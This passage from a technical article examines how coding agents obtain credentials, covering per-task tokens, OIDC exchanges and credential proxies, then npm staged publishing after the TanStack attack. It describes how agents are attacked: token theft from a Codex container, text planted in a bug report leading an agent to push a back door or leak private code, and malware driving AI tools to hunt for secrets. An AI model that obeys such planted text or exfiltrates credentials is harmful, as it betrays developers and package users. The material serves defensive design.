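Expiry would be a bigger problem with the published time limits. Under the same assumptions, a ten-minute ticket like Dosu's has about an 11% chance of still being valid when the developer next looks, a 30-minute device code about 33%, and a two-minute CIBA request about 2%. A coding agent should therefore leave an ordinary message that doesn't expire and request the code only after the developer replies.

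Grouping approvals saves the most time, but a coding agent that requests all six at the start can only describe what it plans to do. When Haack signs a batch of commits, or a maintainer approves a package waiting in staging, they can inspect work that already exists. In the earlier example, the developer could approve the week's pushes together at the start and leave the package release until its contents were final. That would mean two waits instead of six, or 90 minutes of waiting on average.

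## Issuing short-lived or proxied credentials for one task

Those waits disappear if the coding agent has a credential it can use without asking the developer each time. The simplest option is a copy of the developer's own token, but a malicious package on the same machine could steal that token and use it for months. Providers of cloud agents therefore limit how long a credential works, keep it off the agent's machine, or do both.

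People often use "short-lived credentials" to mean any of three arrangements. A provider can create a token for one task and put it in the task's environment. It can give the task a signed proof of identity to exchange for a token. Or it can store a lasting credential on another machine and add it to the coding agent's requests on their way out.

### A token placed in the task's environment

When a developer starts a task in Cursor's cloud service, Cursor gets a token from GitHub and writes it into git's configuration on the cloud machine. Cursor's staff said in the forum thread *Cursor Cloud Self Hosted* that the token comes from the installation of the Cursor GitHub App. A GitHub App is an outside service's registration with GitHub, and installing one gives that service access to repositories. According to OneCLI, which makes a tool that supplies credentials to coding agents, tokens from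 a GitHub App last one hour and cover only the repositories an administrator has granted. The OAuth token from an ordinary user login lasts much longer and covers every repository the user can access.

Any program running in the task can read this bearer token and send it to an attacker. GitHub revokes its Copilot coding agent's token when the session ends.

A one-hour lifetime protects well against someone who finds an old token in a log, but it gives an attacker whose code is already running in the task enough time for an automated attack. Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found a flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that let them run commands in a task's container and take its GitHub token. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise*, the token expired quickly, so the researchers automated both the theft and the misuse.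 Their method worked against several users of the same repository. They told OpenAI in December 2025, and OpenAI fixed the flaw before the findings became public in March 2026.

A token's short lifetime also doesn't limit how long the coding agent has access if the provider keeps renewing the token. Cursor issues a new one whenever the coding agent does git work, so the agent keeps its access for as long as the task runs.

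### An identity token exchanged for an access token

OpenID Connect (OIDC) is a standard for signed tokens that identify a person or a program. Suppose a coding agent on a CI runner has to upload test results to a cloud storage service every night. With OIDC, nobody needs to store a password for that service in the CI system:

1. An administrator configures the storage service in advance to trust the CI system, but only for jobs from one repository and branch.
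2. When the job runs, the CI system issues an identity token. It contains the repository, the branch, the service it is meant for and an expiry time, and the CI system signs it.
3. The job sends the identity token to the storage service.
4. The service checks the signature and compares the contents with the administrator's rule.
5. If they match, the service returns an access token that works for a short time and only for uploads.

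Code in the job can read both tokens, so malicious code can get the same access as the job. This happened in the compromise of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The identity token proves only that a certain job is running, and it contains nothing like the presence bit in a security key's signature.

Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) lists further advantages: the access token can be very short-lived, and the platform can invalidate the identity token once the coding agent finishes. The main drawback is that many services don't accept OIDC tokens, so a platform has to build its own exchange for each one. Cloudflare has a reason to stress this drawback because it sells a credential proxy, but Ganesan's Agent Authenticator also needs every service to cooperate.

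### A credential added outside the machine

A credential proxy works with services that accept only ordinary tokens. The coding agent sends its request without the real credential, and the proxy adds the credential after the request has left the machine.

*Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) demonstrates this with Google's Gemini API, which can run a coding agent in a remote Linux environment. The `gh` program won't work without a token, so Schmid's script gives it a dummy one. When `gh` contacts GitHub, Google's proxy replaces the dummy with Schmid's personal access token, a type of token that users create by hand in GitHub's settings. In the test, the agent cloned a public repository and reported that it was logged in as Schmid. The login is better evidence that the proxy worked, because anyone can clone a public repository without a token.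 The script also turns off git's password prompt, so git reports an error instead of waiting for someone to type a password.

The proxy can't add a header to an encrypted request without decrypting it first, so Cloudflare creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and makes the sandbox trust it. Programs in the sandbox then accept the proxy's certificate in place of the real service's. The proxy can therefore read every request and response, including private code, so the developer has to trust whoever runs it.

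The proxy can also enforce rules that the service doesn't offer. One of Cloudflare's examples allows only requests that read data. Another uses a different token for each sandbox, and a third allows connections to GitHub and npm while the sandbox downloads its dependencies, then cuts off web access.

| Design | What enters the coding agent's machine | What the service receives | Who can read the working credential | When it stops working |
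|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token for one task | The token | The same token | Any program in the task, and the provider | When it expires or the provider revokes it |
| OIDC exchange | An identity token, then an access token | The identity token, then the access token | Any program in the job | When the access token expires, usually after minutes or hours |
| Credential proxy | A placeholder, a limited credential or nothing | The real credential | Whoever runs the proxy | When its owner revokes it, or on an expiry date set in advance |

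### One push from a Claude Code cloud session

Claude Code's cloud sessions use a credential proxy for GitHub. Suppose a developer on a train uses a phone to ask Claude Code to fix a failing test:

1. Anthropic clones the chosen repository into a new virtual machine. The developer's GitHub credentials stay encrypted on Anthropic's servers, and git in the virtual machine gets a separate, limited credential for Anthropic's GitHub proxy.
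2. Claude Code fixes the test and commits the change. By default, it adds a link to the session to the commit message.
3. Claude Code runs `git push`, which sends the commit and the limited credential to the proxy.
4. The proxy verifies the credential and checks the type of push. It rejects any attempt to delete a branch or to push something other than a branch, such as a tag.
5. The proxy replaces the limited credential with the developer's GitHub token and passes the push on to GitHub.
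6. GitHub checks the token's permissions and the repository's branch rules, then updates the branch.
7. The developer reads the changes on the phone and can comment on them or create a pull request.

Nothing in this sequence waits for a gesture. If the developer loses signal in a tunnel after step 1, the push still goes through.

The proxy also handles requests to GitHub's API. Unless the developer has supplied a token, `GH_TOKEN` and `GITHUB_TOKEN` contain only the text `proxy-injected`, and the proxy substitutes the real credential. In a cloud session, `gh auth token` should therefore print only the placeholder, not a real token that could leak. However, a script will fail if it reads `GITHUB_TOKEN` and uses it for anything other than requests through the proxy.

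According to Anthropic, the proxy accepts API requests only for repositories attached to the session and returns an error for others. Trying to download another repository's source archive also returns an error, even if that repository is public. The proxy also blocks GraphQL, one of GitHub's two API formats, probably because GraphQL requests, unlike those in the other format, REST, don't put the repository's name in the web address, where a proxy can easily check it. `gh pr` and `gh issue` therefore don't work, so the coding agent has to use `gh api` or Claude Code's built-in GitHub tools.

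The proxy does not limit which branches a push can update. If the developer's token and GitHub's rules allow it, a coding agent asked to fix a test can push straight to the main branch. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced cloud sessions, said the proxy's checks included, for example, restricting pushes to the configured branch. Anthropic now tells developers to set branch protection rules on GitHub. Developers who relied on the 2025 description and set no such rules have less protection than they think.

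A developer can also undo the benefit of the proxy by putting a GitHub token in the environment's variables. Claude Code passes the token into the virtual machine unchanged. Every command the coding agent runs can then read it, and so can anyone else who uses the environment.

### Hidden credentials that last

For services other than GitHub, Anthropic offers network secrets. The developer stores an API key and lists the hosts it is for. After a request to one of those hosts leaves the virtual machine, a second proxy adds the key to it. Nobody can view the key once it is saved.

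A network secret lasts until someone deletes it, even after the task ends, and it works in every session in that environment, whoever started the session. Archiving an environment prevents new sessions, but sessions that are already running keep its secrets, so the developer should delete the secrets first.

Keeping a secret hidden therefore doesn't make it short-lived. Schmid's personal access token likewise works until Schmid revokes it or it expires. A thief can't copy either credential from the coding agent's machine, but an attacker who misleads the agent six months from now would have the same access as one who misleads it today. A thief can copy a one-hour token but can't use it for long. A provider could get both protections by putting a short-lived token behind a proxy. OneCLI does this for GitHub Apps, using one-hour tokens that it renews and adds to requests itself.

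Adding a network secret also lets sessions reach the hosts listed for that secret, with a few exceptions, even if the environment's network settings would otherwise block them.

If a setup script installs a malicious package, that package could also misuse the key in later sessions. Anthropic keeps a snapshot of the setup script's result for about seven days and starts new sessions from it. The proxy never adds secrets to the setup script's own requests, but the package would be on the disk in every new session. Once a command ran the package, the proxy would add the key to any request it made.

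The proxy never adds network secrets to requests to GitHub or several public package registries, including npm's, so a coding agent can't use them to publish an npm package. The alternative is an environment variable, which is readable. Even after the developer deletes the variable, an existing session keeps the old value until its virtual machine restarts. To stop a leaked token immediately, the developer has to revoke it at the service that issued it.

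### How other services handle credentials

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, each Codex cloud task starts with a setup phase that has internet access and can read secrets, for example to download private packages. Codex cloud then removes the secrets before the coding agent starts work, so a misled agent can't leak them. The agent also has no internet access by default.

This works badly if the code needs a key to run. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a user described a Python program that calls several language models and needs their API keys for as long as the container runs. The setup script could copy the keys into a file, but then the coding agent could read them too. If the user also turned on internet access so the program could reach the models, the agent could send the keys elsewhere. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists secret theft as a risk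 of that setting.

OpenAI recommends a proxy to companies that build their own products on its Agents API. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that loading a key from secure storage into the environment still exposes it to code the coding agent writes. One key has to be readable there, so OpenAI restricts that key to connecting the environment to OpenAI's service.

Secrets in Docker's cloud sandboxes work much like Claude Code's network secrets. According to Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents*, running `sbx --cloud secret set github` makes a GitHub token available to all the cloud sandboxes in the account. A developer can instead limit an API key or token to a single sandbox, but must do so before creating the sandbox. OAuth logins always cover the whole account.

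For a service that Docker doesn't support directly, the sandbox receives a placeholder in an environment variable. Docker's proxy adds the real key to every request for the listed host, even if the request doesn't include the placeholder. A malicious package can therefore use the key without looking for it.

A developer can also accidentally bypass Docker's protection by logging in from inside the sandbox, where the coding agent's software may save the credentials in a file. Docker warns that templates and snapshots made from the sandbox can include that file, so credentials meant for one task may end up in many sandboxes.

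GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has the tightest limits on pushes. According to GitHub's *Application card*, it can access only the repository where it is creating a pull request, and it can push to only one branch, either that of an existing pull request or a new one whose name starts with `copilot/`. It therefore can't push directly to the main branch. It receives only the secrets added to a dedicated `copilot` environment, not the ones the repository's other automated jobs use.

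GitHub has a separate system, Agentic Workflows, for coding agents that run as automated jobs. InfoQ (2026) reports that the system keeps API tokens in proxies outside the agent's container and restricts what the agent can write.

Mistral's Vibe Code Web uses a token that acts for the user. According to Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, the coding agent can do only what both the user's permissions and the Mistral GitHub App's permissions allow. It has to follow the repository's branch protections, but it can push to any unprotected branch that the user can push to.

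Some of these protections disappear when a company runs the coding agent on its own machines. The user who started the Cursor thread had virtual machines that downloaded repositories with a read-only git key, and found that Cursor's agent tried to use the same key for its own changes. Staff replied that this was intentional, because Cursor supplies its own token only on machines it hosts. Similarly, Claude Code's self-hosted environments don't offer network secrets, and the company has to provide the git credentials, although Anthropic lets it create separate ones for each session.

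### When the token expires too soon

Expiry can also stop legitimate work. In *Cursor Cloud GitHub Auth Broken After Token Expiration*, a user reported in summer 2026 that they had merged a coding agent's finished changes into the main branch by hand, but the push from the Cursor cloud workspace failed. It still failed after they successfully logged in again with `gh auth login`.

Cursor puts its token into a git setting that rewrites every GitHub address to include it. Cursor's staff explained that the token renews during activity such as the coding agent doing git work or someone viewing the changes, but not when the user types commands in the terminal. The token in the setting expires about an hour after the last renewal. Git uses the token in the address without consulting a credential helper, so it never used the user's new login.

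The user fixed the problem by deleting the setting and running `gh auth setup-git`. Sending the coding agent a message also worked, because any reply makes Cursor renew the token. Either way, Cursor writes its own setting again the next time the coding agent runs.

The token's expiry stopped the account owner, while the coding agent could have pushed at any time. For short lifetimes to work for both, the provider has to renew the token for manual commands too, or at least report that it has expired. Cursor's staff passed on both suggestions.

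### Connecting an account once

The human act that remains is usually connecting a GitHub account, which the developer does once, before the first task. For Codex cloud, OpenAI describes this as the step that lets Codex work with the developer's repositories and create pull requests. The other services divide it up differently:

| Service | What the developer does | What this authorizes | How to withdraw it |
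|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, through the browser | Approves the connection on GitHub and installs the Claude GitHub App | Cloning any public repository, and working in private ones where the App is installed | Disconnect GitHub in the Claude account |
| Claude Code, through `/web-setup` | Agrees to send the token that `gh` uses to Anthropic | Working in any repository the token can access | Disconnect GitHub in the Claude account, then revoke the token on GitHub |
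| Vibe Code Web | Installs the Mistral GitHub App, selects repositories and authorizes the App | Working in those repositories on the user's behalf | Change or revoke access in GitHub's settings |
| Docker cloud sandboxes | Stores a GitHub token | Whatever the token allows, from every cloud sandbox in the account by default | Remove the secret, then revoke the token on GitHub |

The two ways of connecting Claude Code are less alike than their setup steps. `/web-setup` uploads the same kind of token that antonio built `lend` to keep on the laptop. According to Anthropic, disconnecting GitHub deletes the uploaded copy, but the token stays valid. If the developer logged in to `gh` through a browser, revoking the token on GitHub also logs `gh` out on the developer's own machines, which may make developers reluctant to revoke it.

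A developer who starts two tasks a day, each ending in one push, would have to touch a security key 730 times a year under GitHub's rule for SSH. Once the developer has connected an account, those pushes require no further gesture. As in the device flow, a fingerprint used to log in when connecting the account confirms only that login.

Connecting a GitHub account can give access to fewer repositories than a security-key touch that approves an SSH login, because the login isn't limited to one repository. A developer who selects one repository for the Mistral GitHub App gives it access to that repository only, but with no end date. If they choose "All repositories", the app can also access repositories created later.

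The provider can also change what an existing connection covers. In June 2026, Classmethod's *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web* reported that selecting repositories in the Claude GitHub App didn't restrict cloud sessions, which could reach every repository the connected account could access. Anthropic's current rule for browser connections is narrower. A developer who connected an account and never reread the documentation wouldn't notice that change, or one that widened access.

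Starting a task is also a human act, and a more frequent one, but the developer is authorizing a goal rather than a particular push. In Claude Code's "Accept edits" mode, a cloud session changes files and pushes a branch without stopping for approval. In "Plan" mode, the developer approves the approach before Claude Code edits anything, so the code it will push doesn't exist yet. Scheduled tasks start without anyone present.

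### What a misled coding agent can still do

These designs stop several attacks that would work if the machine held a copied SSH key or a long-lived token. Malware in a Claude Code cloud session can't take the developer's GitHub token, because the token is on Anthropic's servers. A Copilot token stolen during a task stops working when the session ends. In Huang's test, OpenClaw used an editor login to clone an unrelated private repository. It couldn't have done this in a cloud environment with access to only one repository, because there would have been no editor login to use.

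Short-lived or proxied credentials don't stop misuse of access the task legitimately has. Suppose text planted in a bug report causes a coding agent in a Claude Code cloud session to push a back door. The limited credential is valid and the push updates an ordinary branch, so the proxy adds the developer's token and GitHub accepts the push. With Copilot, the back door would go to a `copilot/` branch, where it does less harm until someone merges it. Neither credential system can detect that the code is malicious.

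A misled coding agent can also leak code without leaking a credential. InfoQ notes that an attacker could get information out through files in a repository as well as through external connections. If a Claude Code session has both a private and a public repository attached, the agent could copy confidential files into the public one and push them. The environment's list of allowed websites wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't apply to GitHub traffic.

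A permission can also have effects that its name doesn't suggest. A credential needed only to post comments could change a company's live servers if the project uses a tool such as Atlantis, which changes cloud infrastructure when someone writes a particular comment. Claude Code's auto-fix feature responds to review comments on a pull request and can post replies from the developer's GitHub account, labelled as coming from Claude Code. Anthropic warns that these replies can trigger such tools, and suggests turning auto-fix off in repositories where a comment can deploy infrastructure.

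## Moving the human check to the release or the merge

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The attacker didn't steal a password or a lasting token. TanStack's release job could obtain its own short-lived publishing credential, and TanStack's *Postmortem* explains how the attacker's code got into that job and used the credential. The maintainers had two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity such as a one-time code or a security key, but it didn't prevent the attack because the job published without logging in to anyone's account.

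A project can let automated jobs and coding agents work without interruption and still require a person to approve the result before it reaches anyone else. The person checks a package at release, and usually checks a change to shared code before it is merged into the main branch.

### Why nobody had to approve the TanStack releases

TanStack used trusted publishing, npm's version of the OIDC exchange. A maintainer registers a repository and one of its workflows with npm. A workflow is a file that tells GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI system, what to run and when. Each time the registered workflow runs, it can get a token that publishes the package. The attacker obtained one in four steps:

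1. The attacker opened a pull request from a copy of the repository. A TanStack workflow that measured package sizes ran the attacker's code automatically.
2. That code put malicious files in a cache that the release workflow also used. The attacker then removed all the changes from the pull request and closed it.
3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged somebody else's harmless change, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the cache, and the malicious files ran.
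4. The malware read the job's identity token from the CI runner's memory and sent packages straight to npm. It had broken the tests, so GitHub skipped the workflow's own publishing step.

The release job started at 19:15:44 UTC, malicious packages appeared at 19:20:39, and the job ended eight seconds later. The CI runner creates the identity token only when something in the job needs it, so even a one-minute lifetime would probably have been long enough for the malware to publish the packages. The malware then got a new token from a second job and released another version of each package. npm still states in its documentation that these tokens can't be extracted.

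TanStack had a human check for strangers' pull requests, and its main test workflow waited for an approval that nobody gave. But the workflow that measured package sizes used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which skips that approval. TanStack acknowledges that the release had no human check.

Outside researchers reported the attack about 20 minutes after it happened. TanStack couldn't withdraw most of the packages itself, because npm doesn't allow that when other packages depend on them. Waiting for npm's security team added hours in which people could still install the malware, so a check before the release would have helped much more than one afterwards.

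### How staged publishing works

GitHub, which runs npm, made staged publishing generally available on 22 May, eleven days after the attack. It had planned the feature before then, as GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) shows. Suppose a coding agent on a CI runner fixes a bug overnight and prepares version 2.4.1 of a package:

1. The workflow runs `npm stage publish`. npm stores the package where the public can't install it, and doesn't ask for a second factor.
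2. npm emails the maintainer and scans the package for malware. The approval button on the website stays disabled until the scan ends.
3. The maintainer looks at the package's details on npm's website or downloads the package to inspect it.
4. The maintainer approves the package with 2FA, and npm releases it. Rejecting it also requires 2FA.

The job that staged the package can't approve it. npm requires proof of presence for approval and doesn't accept an OIDC token.

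This proof can be weaker than a touch on a security key. According to npm, a maintainer can approve a package in the terminal with a one-time code, which shows only that someone had access to the code. The code also isn't tied to a particular package, so a misled coding agent with the maintainer's npm login could ask for a code to approve version 2.4.1 and use it to approve something else. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* recommends approving from a trusted device, which rules out the machine where the coding agent runs.

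Staging avoids the short time limits of the device flow and CIBA. *Staged publishing for supply-chain security* (Best, 2026) describes moving the JavaScript library nuqs to staging after the TanStack attack. Best found that staged packages don't expire, and left one waiting for a month. So the maintainer can be asleep or on a flight when the coding agent finishes.

Best first considered pausing the release job until the approval, but a paused job would have used machine time while it waited. Best split the release into two workflows instead, much as Dosu split its login into two commands. The first workflow stages the package and drafts the release notes on GitHub. Until the approval, Best can discard everything and start again. After approving the package, Best publishes the draft by hand, which creates the permanent version tag in git and starts the second workflow. That workflow stops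 if the new version isn't live on npm.

### What the TanStack attacker could still have done

Staging protects a package only if the maintainer also closes the routes that bypass it. npm warns that adding the feature doesn't make an account more secure by itself.

The most important setting makes a trusted publisher stage-only, so npm rejects direct publishing from its workflow. New configurations have had this setting by default since 3 September 2026. Configurations created before 20 May allow direct publishing unless the maintainer has changed or replaced them, so a project that adopted trusted publishing in 2025 may still have the weakness that TanStack had.

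Adding a stage-only configuration doesn't help if the old one remains. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains that a package can have up to ten configurations and that npm accepts a request matching any of them. The maintainer should also set npm to refuse ordinary publishing tokens for the package.

Projects that can't yet use trusted publishing can create a stage-only token, according to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026). npm aims to end direct publishing with tokens that bypass 2FA in January 2027.

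If TanStack had closed these routes, the attacker's token could have put all 84 versions in the queue but couldn't have released any of them. The maintainers would have received emails about packages from two release jobs that had failed, which should have looked suspicious. The attacker would still have had other options:

- **Waiting for a careless approval.** Malware that left the tests working could have changed the package during the build. The maintainer would then have found a malicious package under the expected version number. It would also have had valid provenance, a signed record of the workflow and commit that produced it.
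- **Stealing other secrets.** A release job that installs private packages needs a token to read them, and malware in the job could copy that token.
- **Blocking a real release.** A staged version reserves its number, so TanStack couldn't have staged the real version until someone rejected the fake one.
- **Changing which version people get.** Labels such as `latest` determine what npm installs by default. If the maintainer had let the workflow manage them, the attacker could have pointed `latest` at an old version with a known vulnerability. This permission is off by default for trusted publishers, but stage-only tokens include it.
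- **Taking over a maintainer's account.** TanStack has seven maintainers on npm. An attacker who stole one maintainer's login and second factor could have approved the packages.

### Attacks and adoption since May

On 1 June, an attacker who had compromised a GitHub account got Red Hat's CI system to build and release malicious versions of 32 packages. Commit's *OIDC Provenance Didn't Save TanStack or Red Hat* argues that staging would have held back both Red Hat's packages and TanStack's. Commit sells a service that checks packages for this kind of risk, but its argument is sound if the trusted publishers can only stage releases, not publish them directly.

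*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an attack from September that is closer to what a misled coding agent could do. Someone who could push to a project's main branch changed three lines so that every push started the release workflow. Fourteen minutes later, they rewrote the workflow so it could publish unattended. The malicious version had valid provenance and was the latest one for 35 minutes. The security firm CloudSEK concluded that anyone who could push to the project could in effect publish its package.

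A coding agent that can push to the main branch of such a project can therefore release a package even if it has no npm credential. A stage-only setting prevents this because npm stores the setting outside the repository, so the agent can't change it by editing the workflow.

In October, researchers disclosed a flaw in trusted publishing. Rojas (2026), in *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8*, explains that npm checked a repository's name but not its permanent identifier. If a project abandoned a repository, someone else could claim the name and publish the project's packages. The flaw exposed 1,500 packages (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). New configurations now expire if they aren't used successfully within two days, and the first successful use ties them to the permanent identifier. With a stage-only setting, an impostor could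 only have added packages to the queue.

In the Red Hat and September attacks, the malicious packages were published without first going to a maintainer for approval, so neither attack shows whether a maintainer would have refused them.

Nobody seems to have measured how many projects use staging. In June, Commit found three early adopters: preact, nanospy and nanoid, which had 208 million downloads a week. npm didn't show which packages used the feature, so Commit looked for signs such as the staging command in public workflow files.

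Many more projects could stage their releases. Among npm packages that release regularly, *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found provenance on 51% of the popular ones and 26% of a more random selection. Provenance shows that a package came from a CI workflow, and that workflow could stage releases instead of publishing them directly. The study also counted 119 malicious versions, across 46 packages, that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

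InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* includes comments from one developer who objected that staging helps only if maintainers use it, and another who asked whether npm should enforce it by default. The September change is a partial step toward enforcing it by default, but it doesn't change older configurations.

Projects that try staging may also find it hard to stop. pnpm, an alternative package installer, has an optional policy that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one. Newer versions of pnpm rank a staged release highest. According to Santos-Grueiro, a project that stages one release therefore has to stage all later ones, or installations will fail for people who use the policy. This discourages maintainers from skipping the approval when they are busy, but may also discourage them from trying staging.

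### Approving workflows and merges

With GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, a human check comes before the release. When Copilot pushes to a pull request, the repository's workflows don't run until someone clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub advises checking the workflow files especially carefully, because workflows can have access to secrets and Copilot may have changed those files or the code the workflows run.

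If Copilot finishes a change at midnight, the project's tests won't run until somebody clicks the button in the morning. A repository administrator can turn the approval off, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code could then gain write access to the repository or read its secrets. That risk is small if the project's workflows have only read access and no secrets, but serious if deployment keys are stored among those secrets.

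The next check is review before merging. Copilot pushes to its own branch, and the repository's rules can require a person to approve the pull request before it is merged into the main branch. Without such a rule, someone with write access may merge the change without reading it. Copilot also checks its code for security problems and gets an automated review by default, but neither involves a person.

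Review before merging wouldn't have stopped the TanStack attack. The maintainers merged two harmless changes, and the attacker's code was never in the main branch. In the September attack, the malicious changes went straight to the main branch, so requiring review would have hindered the attacker, unless they could use the maintainer's account to remove the requirement.

heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack plans to name code owners for the folders that hold its workflows. GitHub can require an owner's approval for changes there, which would make it harder for a coding agent to rewrite a release workflow unnoticed.

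| Human check | What waits for approval | What the approver can inspect | What may already have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot workflow approval | Automated tests and other jobs | Changes to the code and the workflows | Copilot has read the repository and pushed a branch |
| Review before merging | The change to the main branch | Changes to the code and the workflows | Workflows have run the new code |
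| Staged publishing | The public release | The finished package | The release job has run with its secrets |

### Whether the approver looks

All three checks depend on someone refusing a bad change, and the players in Wauters's game missed a third of the threats. A package can also be harder to judge than a single command.

The TanStack packages would have been fairly easy to spot by comparing them with their previous versions, because each contained an unexpected 2.3 MB file and a new dependency that downloaded code from GitHub. The malicious code in the September attack would have been harder to spot because it was one line in a 99 KB file.

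Best avoids having to read the whole package by rebuilding it from the same commit on another machine and comparing its hash with the one npm reports for every staged package. If the hashes match, nobody changed the package on the CI runner. This would have caught the TanStack attack, because a clean rebuild from the main branch wouldn't have contained the malware. It probably wouldn't have caught the September attack, because the package's provenance named the attacker's own commit and a rebuild from that commit would have matched. Someone would have had to read the code to spot the malware. The comparison also works only if the project's builds give identical results every time.

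Best had wanted 2FA on every release partly because an unexpected approval request would reveal an attack. That warning works well for a project that releases by hand every few weeks. But if a coding agent prepares a release every night, the maintainer expects a request each morning, and a malicious one won't stand out.

Approving dozens of related packages one at a time is tedious for large projects, so npm is introducing batches that let maintainers approve up to 100 versions with a single 2FA challenge. A batch can include only one version of each package, but the 84 TanStack versions would still have fitted into two batches. A maintainer who didn't look closely could have released them all with two codes.

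Waiting to install new releases can protect users even if the approver checks nothing. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and found that the malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Users who refused to install anything less than a day old would have avoided 36 of the 41 malicious releases. The delay relies on someone else finding the malware in the meantime, and it holds back urgent security fixes. A project could use both protections, since maintainers approve releases and users decide whether to wait before installing them.

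### Actions that can't be held back

A package in a staging queue or a change on a separate branch can wait for review because few people, if any, depend on it yet. Many of a coding agent's other actions take effect immediately. For example, an agent investigating a bug overnight might read customer records from a database, send some of them to an outside service for analysis and then stage a fix. The maintainer can reject the fix in the morning but can't take back the records already sent.

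The TanStack malware did the same kind of damage to people who installed it, copying cloud, GitHub and SSH credentials from their machines. They had to replace every credential it could have reached. One victim, the software company Grafana Labs, completed its internal investigation 16 days after the attack. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the incident affected only the company's GitHub environment and gave no one unauthorised access to customers' production systems. Requiring approval for Grafana Labs' own releases wouldn't have limited what the malware could read.

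Developers can make some of these actions wait for approval by changing the task. A coding agent can draft an email for someone else to send, or prepare a database change without applying it. This doesn't work for reading data, because the coding agent already has the data by the time there is a result to approve. The project has to either limit what the coding agent's credential can read, or require step-up approval before the request and accept that an overnight task may stop until morning.

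## Letting coding agents use credentials with no human check

A developer who doesn't want an overnight task to stop until morning can let the coding agent use a credential without a human check. They can do this by creating a key that signs without a touch or fingerprint, leaving a secret where the agent can read it, or giving the agent its own identity. The choice affects how easily someone can steal the credential, whose name appears on the work, and what the developer has to disable after a theft.

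### A hardware key that needs no touch

OpenSSH can create a security-key credential that signs without a touch:

`ssh-keygen -t ed25519-sk -O no-touch-required`

The server also needs the matching exception in `authorized_keys`, so this suits a company that controls both machines. For example, the company could plug such a key into its own CI runner so that a coding agent can update a test server every night.

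Malware on the runner can't copy the private key, but it can request any number of signatures while the security key is plugged in. The company can limit the damage with `command=`, another `authorized_keys` option, which makes the server run one fixed command for that SSH key whatever the client requests.

The company should create a separate key for the coding agent. The server's login records can then show whether the coding agent or the developer logged in, and deleting that key's line from `authorized_keys` ends the coding agent's access without affecting anyone else.

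GitHub refuses security keys that sign without a touch, but it can't detect every hardware key that does so. If a developer creates a key in Secretive with "Requires Authentication" off, GitHub treats it as an ordinary SSH key, whose signatures have no presence bit. A coding agent on that Mac can then push to GitHub with the key when nobody is present.

### A secret the coding agent can read

The easiest way to drop the check is to put a bearer token in an environment variable or a settings file, where any program can copy it. The hosting service attributes every request made with the token to the developer's account, whether it came from the developer, the coding agent or a thief. Revoking the token also stops everything else that uses it.

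Coding agents commonly use credentials with no human check. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that connect language models to other services. It found that 88% need credentials, 53% rely on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth. A separate survey of public GitHub repositories found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, and 2,117 of those secrets were valid.

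Attackers have also used coding agents to look for such secrets. In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a build tool, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by having AI command-line tools already installed there search for them. A presence check would have protected any SSH keys held in security keys, because the malware would have found only handles, but it wouldn't have protected tokens stored beside the handles.

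### Copilot's own signature

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has its own identity. Until April 2026 it couldn't work in repositories with the "Require signed commits" rule, because it didn't sign its commits. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, it now signs every commit, and GitHub labels them "Verified".

When Haack's commits get that label, Haack has approved each signature. Copilot's label shows that the commit came from Copilot and that nobody has altered it since, but not that a person touched a key or read the code. If a malicious package changed a file before Copilot committed it, the signature would cover the malicious change too.

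Some teams may have relied on the rule to block Copilot, although it never required a person. Those teams now need a different setting, such as mandatory review before merging.

Copilot's commits list Copilot as the author and the person who gave it the task as the co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*. The commit message also links to the session logs, so a reviewer can find out why Copilot made a change. If a coding agent instead commits with the developer's own name and key, a later reader may have no way to tell which of them wrote the code.

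An administrator can turn Copilot off for a whole company without replacing any developer's keys. But giving a coding agent its own identity doesn't by itself prevent theft. If the agent's token is readable, malware can copy it as easily as a developer's.

| | Theft | Attribution | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware key without a gesture | Malware can't copy the key, but can use it while it is connected | The key's owner, or the coding agent if it has a separate key | Remove the public key from each server or service |
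| Readable secret | Any program in the environment can copy it | The developer | Revoke the secret, which also stops its other uses |
| Identity of its own | Depends on how its credentials are stored | The coding agent, and with Copilot also the person who set the task | Turn off the coding agent's access; the developer's keys keep working |

### Gold's case for production access

In *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*, infrastructure engineer Jake Gold (2026) makes a strong case for giving coding agents powerful credentials. Gold's agents have SSH private keys, a Gmail app password, login tokens for Claude and Codex, and a key to Gold's private network. The secrets are stored in a vault, and commands fetch them by name at run time. The agents generally don't need to read the values but still can, so this is a tidier way of giving them readable secrets.

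Gold has run servers for decades, worked as a security engineer and built a coding platform with hundreds of thousands of users. Gold also concedes that the setup has the three features that make theft possible: the coding agents can read private data, they encounter text from strangers, and they can send information out. Gold accepts the risk for these reasons:

- With production access, a coding agent can investigate an outage, read the logs, deploy a fix and check that it worked. Without access, Gold has to do those steps, which is much slower.
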